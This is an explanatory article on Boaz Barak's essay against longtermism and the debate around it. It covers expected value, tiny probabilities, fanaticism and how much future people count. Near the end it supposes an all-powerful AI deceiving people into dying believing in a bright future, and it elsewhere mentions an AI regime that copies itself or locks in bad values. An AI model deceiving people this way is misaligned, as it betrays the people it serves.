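# Boaz Barak's "Why I am not a longtermist" and the replies to it

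## Longtermism and Barak's case against it in outline

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-term" here means at least thousands of years, and often far more. The view developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

Boaz Barak's *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022) is a short essay on why he does not share a view that had recently attracted attention, some of it alarmed. He published it in May 2022 on his blog, *Windows on Theory*, when he was a professor of computer science at Harvard working on the theory of computation. He objects to the philosophy, not to longtermists as people. He writes that many of them give generously to the world's poor, and that some effective altruists have donated kidneys to strangers, which makes them "morally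 better than me". He has since joined OpenAI, where he works on the alignment team.

### The reasoning he was answering

Barak takes his definition of longtermism from Fin Moorhouse's *An introduction to longtermism* (2021). Moorhouse rests the case on three ideas: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and people alive now can predictably affect how their lives go. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If humanity lasts for one percent of that time, it has ten million years left, or 100,000 centuries. At roughly ten billion lives a century, that makes a quadrillion (10^15) future people, the figure Barak also uses.

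Nobody can be sure of affecting such a future, so longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health programme is certain to save 100 lives, while a research project has one chance in 1,000 of saving a million and otherwise saves nobody. The programme has an expected value of 100 lives and the project has one of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, so the project ranks higher, even though it will probably save nobody. If its chance of success were one in 100,000, its expected value would be 10 lives and the programme would rank higher.

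Much therefore depends on the probability. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count, so its probability has to be Bayesian, meaning a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. Two careful people can assign very different probabilities to the same event.

Barak observes that stakes this large lead longtermists to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another irreversible calamity for humanity as a whole. (A commenter later complained that people confuse this with extinction alone, when humanity could also survive but lose its power over events. Barak replied that he meant "irreversible" to cover that.) But he overstates the reasoning when he writes that preventing an infinitely bad outcome has infinite utility. The figures he later criticizes, from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, are enormous but finite,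 and the expected value of a finite stake can be small if its probability is low enough.

### Three beliefs, one of them rejected

Barak points out that three beliefs tend to go together:

1. the philosophy of longtermism;
2. the belief that an existential catastrophe has a very significant chance of happening soon, within a few decades or at most a century;
3. the belief that artificial intelligence is the most significant source of that danger, and a real one in the near future.

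He rejects only the philosophy. He says he "might disagree on specific calculations" about the other two, and he fully agrees that people need to think about and act on near-term risks. He thinks society is already too short-sighted and prepares too little even for dangers that experts have predicted, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and software hacks. He also wants careful thought about any powerful technology that its makers do not fully understand, including AI, and he exempts from his critique AI risks that have already arrived or are likely within a decade.

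Longtermists also distinguish concern about existential risk from longtermism. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) explained why he had proposed the new word in 2017 instead of continuing to talk about existential risk. He noted that people could care a great deal about existential risk without caring especially about the long term, if they thought the risk was high this century and reducing it was worthwhile for the present generation alone. They could also care about the long term but put their effort into political institutions or people's values. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same distinction in an essay that Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini covered in the first issue of their newsletter *Future Matters*.

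Barak's four arguments, as outlined so far, are therefore not meant to answer a reader who fears that AI could kill everyone within twenty years.

### Which longtermism?

Barak opens by describing longtermism as placing "much more weight" on the well-being of all future generations than on that of the current one. In the next sentence he quotes Moorhouse's definition, in which the long-term future is "a key moral priority". Moorhouse's claim is weaker because it allows the present to be a key priority too, rather than ranking it far below the future.

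A third statement, which Barak calls the core of the view, connects them: each of the quadrillion or more people who may yet live is as important as any person today. If every life has equal weight, a quadrillion future people outweigh the eight billion or so now living by about 125,000 to one. This ratio comes from the number of people. Longtermists do not value a future child above a living one, though a reader who stopped at Barak's first sentence could easily think that they do.

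That first sentence better fits strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Greaves and MacAskill argue for this view in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). According to Elliott Thornley's summary of the paper, they claim that its wide adoption would change much of what we prioritise. MacAskill has distinguished the two views by saying that the long-term future is *a* key priority on the ordinary view and *the* key priority on the strong view.

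Barak had some excuse for treating the two as one, because MacAskill originally defined plain "longtermism", in 2017, as the strong claim. He moved to the milder sense in 2019, partly because he expected a lot of resistance to the strong one. The milder sense has lasted. For example, Oxford University Press, the publisher of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), uses the phrase "one of the key moral priorities of our time".

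The case for a weaker form of longtermism predates Barak's post. In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021), David Manheim proposed "regular longtermism", which gives the long-term future as a whole about the same weight as the short term. He was unhappy with both of the usual options. If future lives count in full, they outweigh the present so heavily that a tiny reduction in long-term risk could seem to justify almost any atrocity. If their value shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, a candy bar today is worth more than everything that happens to humanity after the next ten thousand years. Manheim admitted that he had no strong argument for an even split, but thought that giving the far future almost any substantial weight would be a large change from current practice.

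Giving near-term and long-term good equal weight doesn't require splitting a budget equally between them, as a commenter showed with an example from a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. With made-up numbers, spending the whole budget on one project yields 10 units of near-term good, spending it on another yields 10 units of long-term good, and spending it on a third yields 7 of each. Splitting the budget evenly between the two specialised projects yields 5 units of each kind of good, so someone who weights both kinds equally would put the whole budget into the mixed project and get 7 of each.

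Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that the middle position was tenable. He argued that if the future matters at all to the part of us that reasons with numbers, it will matter far more than the present, so no utilitarian calculation will produce an even split. He was content for people to give half of themselves to the long term, but as a compromise between different things they care about. This matters for Barak's essay because if weak longtermism always leads to strong longtermism, refuting the strong view would refute the weak one too.

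The slide needs extra premises, however, which MacAskill listed in a comment under his 2019 post: that everyone should aim impartially for the best outcome, that expected value is the right way to choose under uncertainty, and that the future is big and open to influence. People who think they are allowed to favour their own children, or who refuse to base their lives on tiny probabilities, can reject one of these premises and so avoid the conclusion.

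Manheim at first named Ord and MacAskill as champions of the strong view, but both corrected him in the comments. Ord did not consider himself a proponent "at all", and compared being a longtermist to being an environmentalist, for whom the environment is a core concern but not the only one. MacAskill said that he was not defending the strong view in his next book, and that Greaves did not know whether she accepted it. He suggested that he and Greaves should describe their paper as exploring the case for the view instead of defending it. Manheim then edited his post to concede that he had picked a weak target.

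But the strong view does have adherents. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, insisted that "a fair minority of longtermists" believe their causes to be astronomically more effective than others, and a few others in the same thread defended similar positions. Barak was criticising a view that a prominent paper lays out but only some longtermists hold, and even the paper's authors have reservations about it.

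### The four arguments

Barak gives four reasons, each under its own heading:

1. Nobody can estimate the probability of events decades away to better than an order of magnitude, if that, so calculations that turn on minute fractions of a percent make no sense.
2. With so much suffering in the world now, he cannot accept a philosophy that ranks armchair calculations above living people.
3. Nobody can see a probability go up or down, so work on a risk needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as the number of nuclear warheads for the risk of nuclear war.
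4. Efforts against long-term risks can succeed only through shorter-term advances that are clearly useful and show measurable progress.

The objections to acting on tiny probabilities and to sacrificing the living count mainly against strong longtermism. Manheim observed that, on the strong view, there is a clear case for any measure that can be expected to lower existential risk, and the only way to oppose it is to show that it would raise the risk instead. If the near term also carries substantial weight, a measure's benefits have to be weighed against its drawbacks, and a one-in-a-billion chance of success no longer automatically justifies it.

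Barak also fears that such calculations encourage the attitude that the end justifies the means. Yudkowsky had answered the same worry in Manheim's thread. He wrote that the taboo on committing atrocities for a brighter tomorrow exists because the atrocities almost never bring the promised benefits, whether tomorrow is two years away or a million. Another commenter replied that the stakes of most causes are limited, so better school lunches for thousands of children could never justify torturing hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the stakes in strong longtermism have no obvious upper limit. That reply seems right about the strong view, and it is a reason to prefer Manheim's version, which caps the future's total weight.

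Barak says that we should care less about very distant events, especially those too far away for us to observe. This contradicts the assumption, which many moderate longtermists also make, that future people matter as much as present people. It is still compatible with some weak versions of longtermism, such as Manheim's, which lets people discount the future at whatever rate they find appropriate, so long as they separately place significant value on it going well.

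The demands for measurement and short-term progress apply to longtermism of any strength, because they concern Moorhouse's idea that people can predictably affect the far future, not how much that future matters. A person could accept both demands as advice about method and still call the long-term future a key priority. CrimsonChin, a commenter on the later repost, did roughly that, agreeing with almost all of Barak's points but keeping the label "longtermist".

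Barak and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has built his career on existential risk from AI, disagree in theory but would fund some of the same things. Barak calls seed banks, asteroid monitoring, pathogen research and nuclear disarmament essential. Shulman wrote in Manheim's thread that he chose to work on AI risk largely because the danger could well arrive in his lifetime. Longtermism mattered most to him for projects such as refuges and seed vaults for the survivors of a catastrophe, and he thought it justified modest sacrifices but not fanatical ones.

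### Publication and replies

Barak published the essay on 23 May 2022. In a note at the top, he passes on one response, that anyone who writes a piece with this title is probably "more of a longtermist than 90% of the population". The joke is partly right, because Barak worries about the future more than most people do, but he is not a longtermist by the minimal definition in MacAskill's 2019 post. That definition has three parts: people in the future matter just as much as people today, society currently favours those alive now, and we should act to correct this. Barak believes that society is short-sighted and wants it to act, but he resists the claim of equal importance, and the dangers he lists threaten people who are already alive.

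The essay seems to have drawn no thread of its own on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. David Nash (2022) listed it among dozens of other links in *Monthly Overload of EA* four days after its publication. A forum post with a similar title, *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, makes a different argument. Its author cares more about making the future good than about making it long or big.

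Barak reposted his text unchanged on 6 June 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take existential risk from AI seriously. In a foreword, he said he had written for people who might not know what longtermism was, and meant the closing advice mostly for technical people, not policy makers. He added that the essay came before "some scandals related to longtermism/EA", which he thought should not affect its content. He did not name the scandals, but the most likely one is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading funder of longtermist causes. *Future Matters* put the collapse in the title of its 30 December issue.

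The direct replies to Barak are the comments on his blog post and on LessWrong. Under the blog post, one reader asked whether people on Jupiter would matter less than people on Earth, and why longtermism should involve sacrificing anyone. The LessWrong discussion was longer, and Barak took part in it. One commenter there went well beyond Barak and argued that future people do not matter in themselves, and that only the wishes of people now alive give us reason to protect the future. Another agreed with much of the essay but wrote that, although estimates of how many future lives are at stake may differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, even the lowest are high enough to be compelling.

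## Whether very small probabilities can guide decisions

Barak first argues that claims about minute changes in existential risk make no sense, because forecasts are too imprecise to support them. In physics, there is no point in writing down three significant digits if the instrument is only accurate to one. Barak thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of an event decades away to within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) at best, and he suspects that even this "may be optimistic". He adds that these probabilities are Bayesian, so they are only degrees of belief. People can say "extremely likely", "possible" or "can't be ruled out" about far-off risks, but he thinks it futile to put numbers on those phrases.

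Barak gives the example of a poll that estimates existential risk by combining the answers of 1,000 experts. He writes that what one of them had for breakfast probably moves the result by more than 0.001 percent. This is plausible, since if a bad breakfast leads one expert to answer 6% instead of 5%, the average rises by 0.001 of a percentage point. Yet by the reckoning of Bostrom, whose claim Barak is attacking, a change of that size in the risk itself would be worth far more than 10^20 human lives.

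### Bostrom's sentence

Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion lives. The cut is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20, and its value is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. Both figures can be right only if the expected number of future lives is about 10^40.

The sentence Barak quotes comes from Bostrom's *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), which also gives a far lower estimate. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes the passage with the lower estimate. Leaving out space colonization and minds that run as software, Bostrom puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 lives. At 10^16 lives, the cut of 10^-20 in the sentence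 Barak quotes is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. The other 24 orders of magnitude in that sentence's estimate have to come from settling space and from software minds.

Barak is surely right that nobody could detect a change of 10^-20 in anything, but Bostrom's sentence doesn't depend on detecting one. Bostrom states how much a reduction of that size would be worth, without naming a project that would achieve it. The breakfast problem becomes serious when someone claims that a particular sum of money would buy a particular reduction.

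### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill make that kind of claim about AI safety. They admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective the work is, and start from expert opinion. Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. To be cautious, Greaves and MacAskill assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a 0.001% cut in risk, the same size as Barak's breakfast effect. A $100 gift is one ten-millionth of the billion, so it buys a cut of one in a trillion (10^-12).

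The last step is to multiply by the expected number of future people. On the main estimate of 10^24, the $100 is worth a trillion lives, and that is the only result Barak cites. Greaves and MacAskill also give two lower estimates and apply all three to other risks. Their figures for lives saved per $100, in expectation, are:

| Expected future people | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Further asteroid detection |
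|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10^18 (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective. That estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds, and it is a tenth of the quadrillion people in Barak's own introduction. For AI, then, the comparison doesn't depend on filling the galaxy, although a reader who knew only the trillion-life figure would think it did.

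But the bottom row also supports Barak's argument. In that row, pandemic preparedness falls just short of bednets and asteroid detection falls far short. Only AI safety still beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. The 0.1% is at least below a range of expert answers, but the 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own guess, and they count the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points in their case.

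On the restricted estimate, the AI figure would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to match it. An error of one order of magnitude wouldn't change the result, so Barak's premise, taken literally, doesn't overturn it. But he also said that one order of magnitude might be optimistic, and estimates of a better-studied risk suggest he was right. Greaves and MacAskill cite a paper that used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years. The results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a 12,000-fold difference.

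They consider a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and thinks that spending $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of its value. If there will be 10^14 future people, each $100 would save 0.001 lives in expectation, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of views unreasonable but grant that the issue is contentious.

The main estimate is even shakier, because small probabilities enter it twice. Greaves and MacAskill take their population scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, which puts the expected number of future lives at about 10^30. The largest scenarios dominate any such average. For instance, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, whatever one believes about the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill say they sympathise with readers who distrust this, which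 is why they offer the lower estimates.

All these figures are from the 2021 working paper, which has since become a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. In another chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that, in standard population models, it is not.

### How long the benefit lasts

The restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries. For that to happen, humanity has to survive every century, and preventing a catastrophe in this one does not by itself prevent one in the next. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, argues in his series that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high. He begins with cumulative risk, the total risk over time.

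If every century carries a 1% chance of extinction and Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions hold, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries. That makes 10^12 future people, and $100 spent on AI safety saves one life. If the chance is 10% a century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, and the $100 saves a tenth of a life. That is only four times what bednets achieve, well within Barak's order of magnitude. Longtermists who think this century is very dangerous therefore need to assume that later centuries will be much safer, because otherwise there are fewer future people to save.

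In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) considers the objection that long-run effects may be nearly impossible to predict, in which case the expected value of our actions could depend mainly on short-term considerations, despite the astronomical importance of the far future. He develops two simple models for comparing longtermist projects with "short-termist" ones. Benefits can be lost without extinction, and the sum above applies to those losses too. If each century brings a 10% chance that some later event will erase the difference an action made, that difference lasts about ten centuries on average, even if humanity lasts for a million.

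Greaves and MacAskill answer this kind of worry by pointing to states of the world that persist once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. A regime run by a superintelligent AI might be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely. The argument is convincing for extinction but less so for survival, because a species that survives one century can still die out in the next.

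Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney was replying to Barak, but their work gives his argument better support than the physics analogy does.

### Uncertain risks and small reductions

A change smaller than the error in an estimate can still be meaningful, although the analogy suggests otherwise. If a lorry stands on a weighbridge that is accurate to 20 kilograms and someone puts a brick on it, the lorry becomes heavier by the weight of the brick, even if the display doesn't move. To find that weight, they would weigh the brick by itself rather than weigh the lorry twice.

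Greaves and MacAskill calculate their 0.001% reduction in risk by multiplying the risk by the share of it that the money would remove, not by polling experts before and after the money is spent. If their estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of ten, so is their estimate of the reduction, but it is still a reduction. Random influences on an expert's estimate, such as what the expert ate for breakfast, don't cancel it, because they are as likely to push the average down as up.

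A very small probability can be well understood and worth acting on. Anyone who knows a lottery's rules can calculate the exact chance that one ticket wins, tiny as it is. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Their estimate for $1 billion of AI safety spending is ten times larger, at one in 100,000. Barak's claim that fractions of a percentage point "should raise alarm bells" is too broad.

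His point about degrees of belief is stronger. The cyclist's figure comes from accident records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, so nobody can measure the corresponding probability.

Philosophers can represent this formally by describing a person's beliefs with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One option is then better than another only if it does better on every probability in the range. "Can't be ruled out" might cover everything from 100 lives saved per $100 down to 0.001. AI safety would then do better than bednets at the top of the range and worse at the bottom, so neither would be the better option. That is a problem for longtermists, but it doesn't support Barak's conclusion either, because it gives no reason to prefer bednets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range reaches down to 0.001, though they are less sure of this than of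 their claim about single probabilities.

Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, would give him a reason. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. Someone with this preference might choose bednets because their effect is better documented. Greaves and MacAskill regard the preference as irrational. They also argue that an altruist who has it should mind ambiguity about how the world will go, not about her own contribution. Humanity's chances are already very unclear, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason why funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would make those chances less clear.

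### Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss from believing. Barak compares longtermist calculations to this wager and says that he has never met anyone who chose a religion because it had the grisliest hell. His remark is about what persuades people, and a sound argument can fail to persuade them.

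The commenter on Barak's LessWrong repost who found even the lowest estimates of future lives compelling also responded to the comparison. They agreed that people can safely disregard extreme numbers in most situations, such as Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. But they thought such numbers should count when people ask what to care about most deeply.

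According to the commenter, Pascal's Wager fails because it means picking one god out of infinitely many contradictory ones. The chance of picking correctly is infinitely small, which cancels the infinite reward. Longtermists, by contrast, want the future to go well and aren't committed to any one way of achieving that. Most of them would gladly switch from working on AI to working on asteroids if one were certain to destroy the planet in a hundred years.

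Barak answered that he didn't presume to tell people what to care about. But he thought that almost nobody can probably predict the effects of their actions more than a couple of decades ahead, because humanity has changed so much and is now changing much faster. He added that his employer, which is over 350 years old, does try to manage its endowment for the indefinite future.

He did not discuss the rival gods, but his answer bears on them. The commenter's distinction works for the goal of a good future, but a donor has to choose an action. If every project that might save the far future were equally likely to harm it, the projects would cancel out as the gods do. This is one form of the worry about cluelessness, and Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

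Pascal's reward also differs from the longtermists' because it is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so it doesn't matter how unlikely heaven is. When the stakes are finite, the expected value depends on the probability, as the one ten-thousandth of a life from Bostrom's lower estimate shows. Barak didn't clearly distinguish infinite from finite stakes in his introduction or on LessWrong, where he wrote that he listens if a used-car dealer claims a deal will save him $1,000 but stops listening if the dealer promises infinite utility.

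CrimsonChin, the commenter who kept the label "longtermist", suggested that talk of tiny chances was a useful lie for beginners, like telling children that electrons go in circles. Barak replied that the lie was unproductive because many people would stop there. He was content to use calculations to choose between two charities in similar areas, but he doubted that people do, or should, make major moral decisions that way.

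### The dispute over fanaticism

Even if all the numbers are finite and correct, it is not obvious that we should prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a modest good that is certain. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save nobody, when they could have saved a thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

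The philosophers discussed below argue about such cases without reference to Barak. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Wilkinson grants that this is very counterintuitive, but he accepts it because he finds the alternatives worse.

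In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the problem with a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

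There are three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas find something unpalatable in each:

- Accept the final ticket. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- Refuse a swap somewhere along the line. They call this timidity, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

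Refusing a swap has odd consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. The most natural reason to refuse is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point a bigger prize is hardly any better. How close the world is to that limit may then depend on how much good there has been elsewhere. What we ought to do today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

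Recklessness has a drawback that bears on Barak's slip about infinity. If a large enough finite prize can make any long shot worthwhile, so can an infinite prize, which is better still. A reckless person must therefore prefer the faintest chance of an infinite good to any finite good, however certain. Longtermists' calculations don't require infinite stakes, but longtermists who defend them by accepting recklessness will find it hard to exclude infinite goods.

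The main alternative is to ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes. People often defend expected value as a policy that does well on average over many decisions. As Wilkinson reports, Monton objects that each of us lives only once, and not long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion bet. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life, but argues that morality is different because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and across all those choices even very unlikely successes can happen.

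Nick Smith makes an argument close to Barak's. People have limited time and computing power and can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any rule for making decisions must tolerate a small margin of error. Since people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this permission is itself a rule, and so needs its own margin. Repeating the step makes it permissible to ignore outcomes of any probability, which is absurd. This reply works against the principle that every rule must have a margin, but not against someone who picks a cutoff and admits that it is arbitrary.

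Wilkinson also distrusts the intuitions that make fanaticism look absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined one argument from Beckstead and Thomas and one from Wilkinson. Wilkinson has since defended an argument of this kind against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that longtermism can survive even if people discount small probabilities.

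How much a cutoff for small probabilities matters depends on who is deciding. A cutoff could exclude Bostrom's 10^-20, but one high enough to exclude the one in 100,000 that Greaves and MacAskill assign to spending $1 billion would also exclude the risks that justify wearing a bicycle helmet. They concede that the case is less clear for individuals. At their rates, a gift of $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference, and a donor could sensibly treat that as zero. But if ten million donors all did so, they would together forgo the one-in-100,000 reduction in risk, which none of them would consider too small to count.

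## Whether future people count equally, and whether concern about AI depends on it

In his second argument, Barak refuses to sacrifice living people for "abstract probabilities". Part of this argument repeats his complaint about forecasting, though he adds that our choices probably affect the distant future in chaotic ways. People began to worry about nuclear war, climate change and AI safety only within the last century or the last few decades. The rest of the argument is the moral claim that present suffering comes first and very distant people should count for less.

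He makes that last point in reply to Moorhouse, who compares distance in time with distance in space. Moorhouse thinks a death in a thousand years is as bad as one today, just as a death on the other side of the world is as bad as one next door. Barak rejects the comparison, especially for events too far away to observe. He points out that, for all anyone knows, our actions somehow affect trillions of sentient beings elsewhere in the universe.

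### Mattering less and being harder to help

Barak conflates the claim that distant people matter less with the claim that we know less about them and can do less for them. His example of the unseen beings supports only the second claim. We don't know whether they exist or how our actions could affect them, which is reason enough not to plan around them. But if astronomers found a million of them on one planet and showed that a certain radio signal would kill them all, few people would think the planet's distance justified sending it.

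An expected value calculation already accounts for the second claim. A donor who has a one-in-a-million chance of helping the people of the year 3000 multiplies the benefit by that probability. If she also gives those people less weight because they are hard to help, she counts the same difficulty twice.

Barak could drop his first claim, that distant people matter less, and keep most of his conclusion. If nobody can predict the effects of an action beyond a few decades, it makes sense to help people now, even if everyone who will ever live counts equally. But this reason doesn't apply when prediction is possible. Engineers who bury nuclear waste, for example, have a fair idea of what a leak would do to people living nearby in 500 years. If distant people matter less, those victims count for little even if the forecast is good.

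A commenter on Barak's blog post asked about people on Jupiter. Barak stresses events too distant to observe, so he could answer that people on Jupiter count in full because they could send us pictures. But that answer makes how much people count depend on whether we can observe them, and nobody can now observe a child who will be born in 2050. Barak can hardly think that unobserved people count for little, since he wants society to do more about climate change, which will harm many people not yet born.

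The same commenter objected that speed limits on highways already trade lives against probabilities. A ban on cars would save lives, but hardly anyone wants one. The objection defeats Barak's principle if he means that no living person may ever bear a risk for some other good. It is weaker against a narrower version, because the risk of driving can be estimated from accident records and falls mostly on the people who get to drive fast. In the longtermist case, the probabilities are guesses, and living people make sacrifices for benefits that go to others.

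"Sacrificing" is also a strong word for Barak's example, a donor who gives $100 to AI safety instead of bednets. Money spent on seed banks, asteroid monitoring and basic science could have bought bednets too, and Barak supports all three.

### The argument that future people count for nothing

Moorhouse's analogy has a weakness that Barak doesn't mention. People on the other side of the world already exist, whereas the people of the year 3000 do not, and our choices help determine who they will be. A commenter on the LessWrong repost based a position on this difference. Chance determines which sperm reaches which egg, so almost any decision replaces one set of possible people with another. Nobody thinks we wrong the ones who are never born. The commenter argued that if possible people counted nearly as much as actual people, contraception would be murder, and so would having fewer children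 than one could.

The commenter thought that discounting, a compromise that gives people less weight the further in the future they live, would fail because population growth could cancel it out. Suppose a person's weight halves every 25 years, so that someone living a century from now counts for (1/2)^4, or one sixteenth, of a person today. If every couple had four children, the population could also double every 25 years, growing from eight billion to 128 billion in a century. At one sixteenth each, those 128 billion people would count as much as today's eight billion. If this growth continued, every later generation would have the same total weight, so the sum over all generations would grow without limit.

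A steeper discount keeps the total down. If weight halves every 20 years and the population still doubles every 25, all later generations together weigh a little over five times as much as the present one. But at that rate, a person 500 years away counts about one 33-millionth as much as a person today, so a disaster that killed 30 million people then would be less bad than one death now. The commenter admitted that rates like these conflict with the common belief that we should leave our descendants a habitable planet. They are also too low to keep the total down if digital minds double in number every day, as a longtermist might imagine.

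The commenter concluded that future people are worth "zero" in themselves and that only the wishes of living people count. Many living people want the future to go well. A newly married couple want a safe world for the children they plan to have, and a dying grandfather is more at peace if he expects his descendants to be happy. Once a child is born, the child's own wishes count and override what the parents expected. Longtermists' hopes for the distant future also count, but only as the wishes of a limited number of people.

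The failure of discounting does not by itself justify giving people in the far future zero weight. A population that doubles forever is conceivable but is not a forecast. With a constant population, halving each person's weight for every 25 years into the future works well, because all later generations together then count as much as the present one. Manheim's proposal to cap the weight of the long-term future as a whole would also keep the total from growing without limit, while still giving every person some weight.

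Another commenter's first objection was that the argument proves too much, because one could equally say that malaria victims don't matter and only our desire to prevent malaria does. The person who made the argument reasonably replied that malaria victims exist and have experiences, as we do, whereas future people don't yet.

The second objection was that if the aim is for grandfather to die happy, we could lie to him. An all-powerful AI with this goal might let everyone die believing in a bright future that never comes. The author wasn't sure how to avoid this, but thought the deception would be so elaborate that making the future good would be simpler. This doesn't answer the objection, because it makes the welfare of future people depend on how hard it is to fool us. A better answer would be that grandfather wants his descendants to be happy, and a lie leaves his wish unfulfilled even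 if he never finds out. But the original comment said we are protecting our "own ability to believe" in a human future, which a lie can also protect.

Barak expected each generation to look after the next, which protects the distant future one generation at a time. This might not prevent a harm that skips generations, such as a poison that does nothing for 150 years.

Barak wrote "I really like this!" under the comment. His reasons were that most people already care about the future and aren't utilitarians, so calculations about hypothetical people don't appeal to them. These reasons concern what persuades people. They leave open how much future people matter, and Barak didn't say that future people are worth zero.

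### Whether fear of AI needs longtermism

Seven weeks before Barak's essay, Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) made a similar point from inside effective altruism. Alexander cited a forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He argued that if the forecast was right, a badly designed AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and people could object to that without a theory about the distant future. He thought longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" would rarely disagree in practice.

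Alexander had to invent a case in which a longtermist would disagree with someone who counts only present people. In it, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present people is indifferent. A longtermist prefers to prevent the war, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations from being born. Alexander doubted that real choices ever look like this.

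Barak agrees with the main point, writing that most people would want to act if someone made a convincing case that humanity faced near-term destruction. A commenter on his repost complained that longtermism had made human survival harder to defend. The commenter said people used to answer "I prefer humans not to go extinct" with "Obviously, duh", but now looked for mistakes in MacAskill's reasoning, as if the case for survival depended on it.

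MacAskill defended the longtermist framing in a comment on Alexander's essay. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, because the best means can change. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would move on to other things. They might also neglect outcomes that kill nobody, such as an AI that locks in bad values forever. He also worried that people who heard how powerful AI could be, but cared only about the present generation, might decide that "a digital immortality of bliss" was worth the risk and try to speed AI up.

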